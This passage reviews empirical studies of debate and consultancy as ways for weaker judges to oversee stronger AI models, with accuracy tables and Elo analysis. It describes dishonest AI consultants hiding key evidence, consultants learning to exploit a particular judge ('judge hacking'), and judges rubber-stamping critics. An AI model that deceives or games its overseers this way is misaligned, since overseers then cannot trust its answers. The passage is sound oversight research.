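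The judges' mistakes give a better reason to expect debate and consultancy to diverge as the AI becomes more skilled. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would presumably hide it better. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. But the dishonest debater would improve too, and the study could not establish which effect would be larger.

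### Training Claude 2 to win

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 as debaters. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. Its reward was the judge model's score for its answer minus the score for its opponent's answer. Training made the debaters better at winning, and so did having them write several arguments and submit the one that most convinced a judge.

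Judge accuracy didn't clearly rise with the debaters' Elo ratings, but it rose from 73.1% to 77.7% on 500 held-out questions when Radhakrishnan trained the judge on the correct answers. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, so debate's advantage over direct answering grew from about 6 points to about 11 after training.

This is the clearest exception to the pattern in the later studies. Radhakrishnan thought the flat result probably reflected the limits of the models at the time. The format may also have mattered, because neither debater could respond to what the other had written. Accuracy fell sharply when one debater was rated much higher than the other, which fits the theoretical requirement that debaters be evenly matched.

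### The first pair of diverging curves

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measured how judge accuracy changed across 20 debaters, which the team made from four models by varying how much help each received in choosing its arguments. With "best-of-16", for example, a model wrote 16 arguments and GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, picked the most persuasive. Some debaters also revised their arguments after reading criticism. Each debate had three rounds, and the team limited the transcript to 900 words so that debaters couldn't win just by writing more.

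To rate the debaters, the team ran a tournament of four rounds in which each played opponents of similar strength. Every match covered 291 questions, and the two debaters swapped sides and played them again, so that neither benefited from getting the easier answers to defend. GPT-4-Turbo judged. The researchers then looked for the set of Elo ratings that best reproduced the win rates, using the standard formula for the chance that a debater rated $E_1$ beats one rated $E_2$:

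$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

The zero point for the ratings was Claude 2.1 without any selection. Because these ratings don't require knowing the right answers, a developer could use them on questions that no one can yet answer.

A second pair of ratings does use the right answers. Let $E^C$ be a debater's rating when it argues for the correct answer and $E^I$ its rating when it argues for the wrong one. When the debater faces a copy of itself, the judge should be right with probability

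$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}$$

If a debater's rating is the same whether it argues for the correct answer or the wrong one, the judge is right half the time. If its rating is 200 points higher when it argues for the correct answer, the judge is right 76% of the time. Adding 100 points to both ratings doesn't change the judge's accuracy. More persuasive debaters therefore make the judge more accurate only if their rating rises more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

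Khan and colleagues found that debaters with higher overall ratings also had a larger advantage when arguing for the truth. They then had each debater play against itself on 400 different questions. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating for each of three judge models.

In consultancy, unlike in debate, selecting for persuasive arguments made judges less accurate, because it helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had made them good at arguing for true answers and bad at arguing for false ones, which left more room for improvement in the latter.

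At the persuasive end of the curves, with GPT-4-Turbo arguing and using best-of-16, judge accuracy was as follows.

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the model judge's accuracy when guessing and its accuracy when it could read the story, while consultancy closed about 13%. These figures come from only about 50 questions, but debate also beat consultancy on the larger set of 400.

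The paper plots the accuracies for the less persuasive debaters but doesn't print the numbers. Its ratings show how widely the debaters varied. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 scored 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 scored 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 scored −60. The first of these should beat the last in about 76% of debates, and GPT-3.5-Turbo without selection was weaker still.

The team also tested the 79-point and −60-point debaters with human judges. Like model judges, people were less accurate with both of these weaker debaters than with GPT-4 models, where they had been right in 86% to 92% of debates in every experiment. But the two weaker debaters gave very similar results despite being 139 points apart, whereas the 62 points between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo made a clear difference. Ratings from model judges therefore seem to be only a rough guide to what persuades people.

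### A judge that believed almost everyone

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, raised a problem with the downward curve in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments believed the consultant about 90% of the time, and such a trusting judge will do badly in consultancy almost regardless of what the consultant says.

Simple arithmetic shows how badly. Let $w$ be the share of consultancies in which the judge sides with the consultant, and $a$ the share of correct answers that it accepts. In assigned consultancy,

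$$\text{judge accuracy}=\tfrac12+a-w\le\tfrac32-w$$

If $w$ is 90%, accuracy can't exceed 60%, even if the judge accepts every correct answer. An accuracy of 54% would mean accepting about 94% of correct answers and 86% of wrong ones. When Khan and colleagues fitted the downward line, they added a point to their data at 50% accuracy and a 100% win rate. That point is correct, but part of the slope therefore comes from arithmetic rather than measurement.

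Debate has no such ceiling, because the judge can't agree with both sides. The two curves therefore have different horizontal axes. In consultancy, a higher score means that the judge agrees more often, and in debate it means that a debater beats other debaters more often.

This weakens the evidence for how steeply consultancy declines, but not the evidence that debate improves. A credulous judge can still be a fair test, since a real overseer might be credulous too. But the human judges in the same study were harder to fool. They were right in 78% of consultancies with the most persuasive consultants, so debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human judges, compared with 22 points with the model judge.

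Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reran the comparison with a more sceptical judge. An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with their consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained to persuade it, so they trained the judge on human verdicts from the two earlier studies. This made it more accurate and brought its stated confidence closer to how often it was right.

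The debaters and consultants were copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a small open model. They first learned from transcripts of earlier debates and then practised by self-play. At each turn, the model in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the program played each version of the debate through to the end. Training then made the model more likely to write the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. Consultants trained the same way but without an opponent.

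During this training, the debaters' win rate against the other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 new questions. The consultants also became more persuasive, winning the judge over about half the time, up from 36%, but judge accuracy showed no clear trend. With a better judge, accuracy still rose as debaters improved, but it no longer fell as consultants became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with debater skill in their reading tests, though not on other kinds of task.

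Accuracy with consultancy stayed flat here, but more training or a stronger consultant might have pushed it down again. The trained consultants persuaded this judge only about half the time, far below the 90% in the earlier experiment. An 8-billion-parameter model may have been too weak to exploit a judge based on GPT-4-Turbo.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested two stronger versions of consultancy. In one, the judge rates two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the program combines the ratings to correct for a judge that is generally too trusting or too suspicious. In the other, called double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote.

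| Protocol | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultancies rated separately | 72% |
| Two consultancies read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate led ordinary consultancy by nine points, seven of which came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. That leaves two points for the debaters' responses to each other and any benefit of training against an opponent. In another test, debates were equally accurate with and without a chance to reply. This fits poorly with the original theory, which relies on rebuttal. Either these small models were bad at rebuttal, or the judge didn't make use of it.

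Training against an opponent seems to have taught the debaters better habits. By the end, they quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted 70% less, though that figure is uncertain, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. The team also tested both on GPT-4o, a judge that neither had trained with. The versions of the debater that did well with one judge did well with the other, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to appeal to quirks of one judge. This is an early sign of judge hacking, though it hadn't yet lowered the judge's accuracy.

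### What a hidden story can test

These experiments are a good test of whether a protocol gets relevant evidence to a judge who lacks it. They show that a lone speaker can win by omitting evidence and that a speaker for the other answer can often supply it. Khan and colleagues found that 74% of the human judges' mistakes in consultancy involved failing to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant, while 67% of their mistakes in debate involved an honest debater who had chosen poor quotations.

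Debaters' skill at finding evidence may also explain much of the upward curve. The stronger debaters used more verified quotations and invented fewer. In another experiment, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. So stronger debaters are better partly because they can find the right lines in the story. Once both debaters can find the best lines every time, this skill should stop raising accuracy, and the curve may then level off or turn down. Arnesen and colleagues consider the relationship between skill and accuracy unclear among the earlier study's strongest debaters, which were at about GPT-4's level.

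The information gap stays fixed along these curves. A better debater argues more persuasively, but it has the same 5,000 words and the judge is just as intelligent. GPT-4-Turbo was at least as capable as every debater it judged in the tournament, so the curves can't show how well debate works when the debaters reason better than the judge.

A short story also leaves little room for obfuscated arguments, because both debaters can search the whole text and software settles any dispute about its wording. Khan and colleagues note that without a way to verify quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct. Experts also rely on knowledge that they can't easily cite, which the quotation tool can't verify.

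The experimenters also told every debater and consultant which answer to defend. According to *Research Update RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy*, no published work had trained debaters that could choose their own answers before its team did so with reinforcement learning.

Khan and colleagues tried debate without hidden text before they settled on QuALITY. They tested GPT-4 as both debaters and judge on ten standard benchmarks, and on nine of them debate was less accurate than GPT-4 answering alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They also had Claude 2, a weaker model, judge debates between GPT-4 debaters on a broad test of academic knowledge, and it did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments to benefit from debate, and recommended trying again with the next generation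 of models.

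## Nine tasks with weaker models as judges

Hidden-text tests don't show whether a protocol helps a judge who can see everything but reasons less well than the AI. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran tests with and without hidden text on nine sets of questions, using one debater model and four judges of different strength. Their study is still the widest comparison of debate, consultancy and direct answering on common tasks. The models are several generations old, so the ranking of the protocols matters now, rather than the accuracy of any one judge.

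### The questions and the judges

The team took 128 questions from each set, gave each question one right and one wrong answer, and made about five million model calls in all.

In three of the sets, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could: QuALITY, BoolQ and GPQA. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a model can often answer them from memory. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions, for which the debaters were shown an expert's explanation of the right answer.

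In five sets the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These were GPQA again without the explanation, MMLU's exam questions, TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, GSM8K's grade-school word problems and PrOntoQA's artificial logic puzzles. A puzzle might state that Fae is a cat, add some rules about cats, and ask whether Fae eats plants. For these puzzles, the team made the wrong answer by swapping "is" and "is not" in the correct chain of reasoning. The ninth set, MMMU, has college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

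Gemini Pro 1.5 played every debater and consultant. Debates ran for three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote at the same time, with a limit of 150 words per turn. For each turn, the model wrote four versions and used the one it rated most persuasive. In consultancy, the team ran every question twice, so that the consultant argued once for each answer. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The gap in ability between the arguing model and the judge therefore widened only through the use of weaker judges, which were also less accurate when answering directly.

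### Debate against consultancy and against no help

Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on all three kinds of task. The evidence is most limited for questions with images, which were tested with one question set and one judge. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy significantly worse on these questions in their main text, but in an appendix they report low p-values except on the image questions.

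Debate did less well against direct answering. The paper charts the accuracies and gives p-values for the closest comparisons. The team calculated each p-value by randomly shuffling the protocol labels on the results 10,000 times and counting how often a difference at least as large appeared. They treated p-values below 5% as significant.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, text hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, nothing hidden |
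|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct answering didn't clearly differ (p = 0.11).

When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did worse than direct answering for both the strongest and the weakest judge. The team gives little weight to either result. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so judge and debaters were equally capable, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn anything from the arguments. The other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, were about equally good, but debate clearly helped only one of them. With four independent tests, at least one p-value of 0.037 or lower would turn up about one time in seven even if debate made no difference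 to any judge.

Hidden text didn't make debate a substitute for reading, either. Every judge did best when it could see the text itself, even Gemma 7B.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training put debate at a disadvantage. Developers choose training methods partly by how well models answer benchmark questions directly, and users mostly ask direct questions, so models get little practice at weighing a debate. Training judges on debates might help, as it did when Radhakrishnan tried it with Claude 2 on hidden stories.

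The team read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 of them about logic puzzles. In 11 of those 12, the judge itself made a logical error, and the honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case. In the hidden-story studies, by contrast, many verdicts were wrong because the honest debater had missed the best evidence. The judge's logical errors are a harder problem, because a better debater can find better quotations but can't make the judge follow an inference.

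The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and the judge failed for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater read it in its own favour. In two more, the honest debater argued poorly, and in another two, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. These are small samples, and because this judge was as capable as the debaters, a weaker one might fail in other ways.

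Several changes that should have mattered made little difference. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* found a similar result when it removed rebuttals in more recent tests. Accuracy also didn't fall substantially when debaters wrote a single draft instead of submitting the most persuasive of four. Kenton's team calls both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, since rebuttal is supposed to expose lies and picking the most persuasive draft is a rough substitute for training. Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict either changed nothing or lowered accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better arguments.

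### When the AI chooses its own answer

For open consultancy, the team reused the existing consultancies in which Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for the answer it gave when asked directly. For open debate, they kept every debate and treated the debater with that answer as the protagonist, while its opponent defended the other answer.

In open consultancy, judges found the AI about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, they accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. The AI was usually right, so the results for wrong answers come from only about 46 questions with hidden text, 102 ordinary questions and 37 with images.

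A judge that is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one gains nothing by rejecting some answers. Suppose it accepts 90% of answers whether or not they are right, and the AI is right 84% of the time, as it was on ordinary questions. The judge is then correct 77% of the time, but would be correct 84% of the time if it accepted every answer. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, the AI would receive about as much for a mistake as for a correct answer.

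Yet judges were more accurate overall with consultancy. On tasks with hidden text, they were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did better with consultancy. The ranking reversed even though no one wrote new arguments. Accuracy in debate stayed the same because the debates were the same, but consultancy improved because the share of consultants arguing for a wrong answer fell from 50% to between 12% and 29%.

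The AI's accuracy also determines how much debate must gain on wrong answers to make up for its losses on right ones. On questions with hidden text, the AI gave about seven right answers for every wrong one, so for each percentage point debate lost on right answers, it had to gain about seven on wrong ones. It had to gain about five on ordinary questions and 2.4 on those with images.

The team corrected these results in July 2024. Its code had selected consultancies that matched the weak judge's answer instead of the consultant's, which made open consultancy look less accurate than it was.

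Judges accepted wrong answers more often when the AI had chosen them than when the experimenter had assigned them. Kenton's team thinks this is because the AI's own mistakes come on harder questions, where the judge is also more likely to go wrong. Assigned consultancy, which splits evenly between right and wrong answers, therefore exaggerates how often a capable AI argues for a wrong answer, but it also exaggerates how easily a judge can spot one.

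### Better debaters helped mainly when text was hidden

The experiment on debater skill used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four arguments. They gave only opening statements. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings, drawn equally from the nine tasks, and the team fitted Elo ratings to the results. The team's Elo formula divides rating differences by 500 instead of the usual 400, so a 100-point lead corresponds to a 61% win rate rather than the usual 64%.

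On tasks with hidden text, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On ordinary questions, the debaters' ratings were closer together and judge accuracy varied less between debaters. The overall effect was small, and weaker than the one Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY.

Every debater had a higher rating when arguing for the right answer, and the advantage was especially clear on questions with nothing hidden. But better debaters make the judge more accurate only if this advantage grows with skill, and it grew only slightly on hidden-text questions and showed no clear trend on the others. The team's explanation is that judges depend more on the debaters for information when they can't see the text themselves.

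On ordinary questions, the judge's accuracy stayed flat as debaters became more persuasive, which is mildly reassuring about deception. This result can't show how debate copes with a large capability gap, because the judge was at least as capable as every debater. Results were similar when the judge was Gemini Pro 1.0, which was weaker than some of the debaters, except that Gemma 7B did relatively better.

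In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) credit Panickssery with smaller, exploratory experiments on the same trend, using only mathematics problems. The experiments used 100 problems from GSM8K, each with a generated wrong answer and a worked solution supporting that answer. Seven models, ranging from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, debated each other in a round robin of single-turn debates. The judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

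Debate was only slightly better than assigned consultancy and didn't consistently beat direct answering. More persuasive debaters didn't make judges more accurate, perhaps partly because of how the judges rated them. All four judges, including GPT-4o, ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above the more capable GPT-4o, and both Llama judges put GPT-4o last. The judges also seemed to prefer debaters related to them. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked itself first, and Llama 2 7B ranked a larger model from its own family first. Since a higher rating didn't reliably mean a more capable debater, the lack of improvement in accuracy is weak evidence about what happens as the gap in mathematical ability between an AI and its judge grows.

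### Is assigned consultancy too easy to beat?

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, by Michael and colleagues, introduced consultancy as a baseline in experiments with human debaters. Later studies adopted it, and most of the evidence for debate is that it beats consultancy. But Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because in a debate someone always argues for the right answer. In experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, hearing a case for each answer accounted for most of debate's lead over ordinary consultancy. Kenton and colleagues wanted debate to pass a stronger test, a significant lead over direct answering. Outside the hidden-text tasks, only one of their four judges, GPT-3.5, showed such a lead.

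Roger proposed open consultancy in 2024 as a better baseline. In his version, described in *Confirmation bias*, the AI picks an answer and justifies it, a judge rates how likely the answer is to be right, and training rewards the AI for a high rating. After training, the developer takes the AI's choice as the answer. If true answers are usually easier to defend, even an AI that doesn't care about the truth should learn to choose them.

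A trained consultant can beat debate when the judge's errors are random, but can do worse when they are systematic. In an invented example, a judge scores arguments out of 100, giving true answers 60 on average and false ones 55, with a random error of about 15 points each time. A debate decided by comparing the two scores picks the truth 59% of the time. The consultant can't predict the random error, so it gets the highest average score by always arguing for the true answer, and it is right on every question. But if the judge has a bias that puts false answers five points ahead, the consultant learns to argue for the false answer every time, while debate is still right 41% of the time.

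The example assumes that an argument is equally convincing with or without a rival beside it. Supporters of debate reject this assumption. A person who knows little mathematics might believe either a consultant who argues that the square root of 3 is a fraction or one who argues that it isn't. In a debate, that person would at least see that one argument must be wrong, and each side would have a chance to show where the error is.

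The even split is also useful in experiments because blind agreement with the AI then scores only 50%. When the AI is usually right, blind agreement scores well, which leaves little room to see whether a protocol adds information. But an even split can't test whether people defer too much to an AI they know is usually right, as *Confirmation bias* points out. Debaters can choose their answers too, so open debate is the fairer comparison for open consultancy.

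Kenton and colleagues tested a weaker form of open consultancy than Roger's, because they never trained the consultant to be convincing, but it was still hard to beat on judge accuracy. By 2026, Elasky and colleagues were using open consultancy as their main baseline when testing whether a critic helps.

### Measuring whether the truth pays

Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure whichever baseline is used. They give the example of a judge who believes whatever answer the AI chooses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of GSM8K problems, so such a judge would score very well.

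They propose measuring how much more an AI earns by arguing for the truth. Let $p_T$ be the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the AI argues for it, and $p_F$ the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the AI argues for that one. The agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_T-\log p_F$$

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who always believes the AI gives a difference of zero. The experiments used squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite scores, which simplifies the formula to $2(p_T-p_F)$, with a maximum of 2.

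The experiment used 100 GSM8K problems, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had no calculator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku argued both with and without one, and DeepSeek-V3 argued only without one.

| What the judge had | Agent score difference | $p_T-p_F$, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 1.24 | 62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 |
| Assigned consultancy | 0.28–0.37 | 14–18 |
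| Debate | 1.37–1.42 | 68–71 |

Debate beat direct answering by six to nine points, unlike in the exploratory experiments on the same kind of problem. Consultancy was far behind both. Sudhir and colleagues attribute this to letting the judge ask questions, which they think allows a consultant to manipulate the judge. However, they also changed the consultants' prompt to say that it didn't matter whether their answer or arguments were correct. Either change could have caused the drop. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy when they let judges ask questions in a preliminary experiment.

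In its squared-error form, the new measure is closer to the old one than it looks. When half the consultants are wrong, the average probability the judge assigns to the right answer is $\tfrac12+\text{ASD}/4$. This gives 57–59% for consultancy, 81% for direct answering and 84–86% for debate, the same order as under the old measure. The new measure shows what a developer would be rewarding, but it doesn't remove debate's advantage from always presenting both sides.

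Sudhir and colleagues also looked at whether more capable AIs gain more from arguing for the truth. They measured capability by the reward an AI could expect if it leaned towards whichever answer earned more reward. The agent score difference rose with this measure in all four versions of debate, and rose more steeply when the judge read a single argument. In consultancy, the slope was positive in two versions and negative in the other two. The upward slope for debate is weak evidence about stronger AIs because it comes from only five set-ups of three models. Also, when a model debates a copy of itself, the capability measure and the score difference are both calculated from the same probability. As long as the judge leans towards the truth, they tend to rise together whether or not the AI has become more capable.

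## How weak a judge can be before debate stops helping

In Google DeepMind's 2024 tests, the weakest judge could see all the information in some tasks, and there it did worse with debate than alone, perhaps because it couldn't follow the arguments. Elasky and colleagues used newer models to study when a critic helps a weaker judge decide whether a stronger model's answer is right. Another team tested whether weak judges do better when the AIs stop arguing and try to agree.

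### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a grid only if every cell matched. The critic, a second copy of the proposer's model, first said whether it agreed with the solution, and then the two exchanged speeches. The baseline was open consultancy.

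| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Stronger model alone | Judge alone | Gap, in points | Debate's gain in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | +15.7 |
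| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | +14.0 |

The size of the gap doesn't predict the gain. The larger Qwen pair has the smallest gap and gains 14 points, while the smaller Qwen pair has a wider gap and gains nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have almost the same gap as the larger Qwen pair but show no clear benefit. Gemini's gap is about six times that of the larger Qwen pair, but its gain is the same.

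The judge's own solve rate also fails to predict whether debate helps across the two tasks. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its problems and didn't. On code alone, however, the strongest of the three judges was the only one to benefit, so judge strength may still matter within a task. Small gains are also possible in the two near-zero results, because the experiment could reliably detect only gains above about three points for gpt-oss and five for the smaller Qwen pair.

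Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, but the drop is larger as a share of wrong answers only. The published counts imply that judges with a critic still accepted about 33% of wrong answers for the larger Qwen pair (down from 61%), 47% for Opus (down from 70%) and 22% for Gemini (down from 49%).

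### A better critic and a judge that checks

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, but this can't explain why some pairs gained from a critic and two didn't. All five stronger models, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing, were better at checking. They solved 60–74% of problems but classified 76–91% of answers correctly.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the proposed answer without any speeches. The judge must also check what the critic says rather than just summarise it.

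| Pair | Debate's gain, in points | Critic's lead over the judge, in points of macro-F1 | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy | The same, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B/35B | +14.0 | +19 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro/3 Flash | +14.0 | +18 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6/4.5 | +15.7 | +12 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +1 | 67% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B/20B | +1.4 | −6 | 82% | 31% |

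The critic's leads in this table are calculated from the error counts that Elasky and colleagues published. They describe the gpt-oss critic as only slightly behind its judge, but by their counts it is about six points behind.

One programming problem asked for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposer's program treated $s=n$ as possible, but the smallest possible total is $2n-1$, which occurs when every other node is a child of the root. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, saw that the total can't be less than 5, and rejected the program. The critic had given the judge a small claim to check, so it didn't need to solve the whole problem.

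The gpt-oss judge failed at a simpler check. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1, and the critic identified that input as the problem. In its table of test cases, the judge wrongly treated the program as having a special rule for 0, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds, either because the judge doesn't check a much better critic or because the critic is no better than a judge that checks. Claude Opus produced the checking rates by labelling the judge's behaviour in samples of the transcripts, and no human verified its labels. Sampling error could explain Qwen3-4B's fall from 67% to 53%, but the fall for gpt-oss is far too large for that.

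It is also unclear how much the successful judges relied on their own checking. Their scores were within about three points of the critic's. In a later analysis, the same team found that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The team concluded that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a checking rate of 98%. Some of the drop may be due to harder questions, which critics tend to get wrong, but a judge can also appear to check a claim while following the critic's reasoning. Such a judge has little protection against a deceptive critic, even though it benefits from an honest one.

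Adding a second consultant was not enough alone to help the judge on code. Elasky and colleagues tried two consultants that each wrote and defended their own solution. Compared with one consultant, macro-F1 rose by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 for the smaller pair. A second consultant helped more in the hidden-story experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, where the two had to defend opposite answers and one always argued for the correct answer. In the code experiments, both consultants could be wrong, and neither examined the other's work.

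### The same debates with a stronger judge

To separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the debate's quality, Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a second judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which matched the debaters. They also tried a simpler prompt with both judges.

| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
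| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 |

The score under debate stayed close to the critic's own score of about 0.86. Nearly all the change in debate's advantage came from the score under consultancy, where the judge had only its own ability to rely on. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

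Part of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the consultancy judge worse. Its instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and build an independent check sometimes led the weaker judge to invent faults. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a list-indexing bug that the preceding line of code had already prevented. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. However, the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because more of its verdicts were in a form the software couldn't read.

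Weakening the judge barely lowers the score under debate, as debate's supporters hope, but lowers it by 5 to 11 points under consultancy. However, the comparison covers only two judges, and the weaker one still solved 65% of the problems alone. Qwen3-4B judged different debates, which had a weaker critic, so its null result doesn't show how weak a judge would have to be before scores fell in Qwen3.5-122B's debates.

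### A capability floor

In June 2026, the same team added three sets of competition mathematics problems to its online write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* The team now claims that debate helps only when the judge is above a capability floor, which differs between domains. Below that floor, judges summarise arguments instead of checking them, and make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do check.

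| Mathematics pair | Macro-F1, answer without speeches | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B/35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B/20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The team counts the first two rows as successes, which brings the total to five of eight pairings across code, logic and mathematics. But consultancy is a weak baseline here, because the proposer's speeches lowered all three judges' scores. Compared with having the judge read the answer without speeches, debate raised the score by about five points for the larger Qwen pair, made no difference for gpt-oss and lowered it by five points for the smaller Qwen pair. For gpt-oss, the critic only reversed the drop caused by the proposer's defence.

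The floor is more consistent across code and mathematics under this stricter comparison than under the team's own. Qwen3.5-35B benefits on both, gpt-oss-20B benefits on neither, and Qwen3-4B either gains almost nothing or does worse. This removes the main reason for thinking that gpt-oss-20B is below the floor on code but above it on mathematics.

The floor is still more of a description than a prediction. The team identified it by looking at which judges benefited, so it can't explain why they did. A proper test would measure a new judge's ability to check claims, use that to predict whether debate will help, and then run the debates. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar audit before anyone uses debate to assign rewards. A developer would compare the critic with the judge on a small set of labelled answers, then read some debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.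 This is practical for code but much harder for questions where nobody can supply the labels. A judge that passes on easy questions may also be below the floor on harder ones.

The team originally left mathematics out because models often reached the right final answer through illogical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which they were unlikely to have memorised. A critic can then find a real error in the working, and the judge can confirm it, but rejecting the answer would still be a mistake. The score in such a case is a poor measure of whether the judge understood the argument.

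### Objections to the measure and the critic

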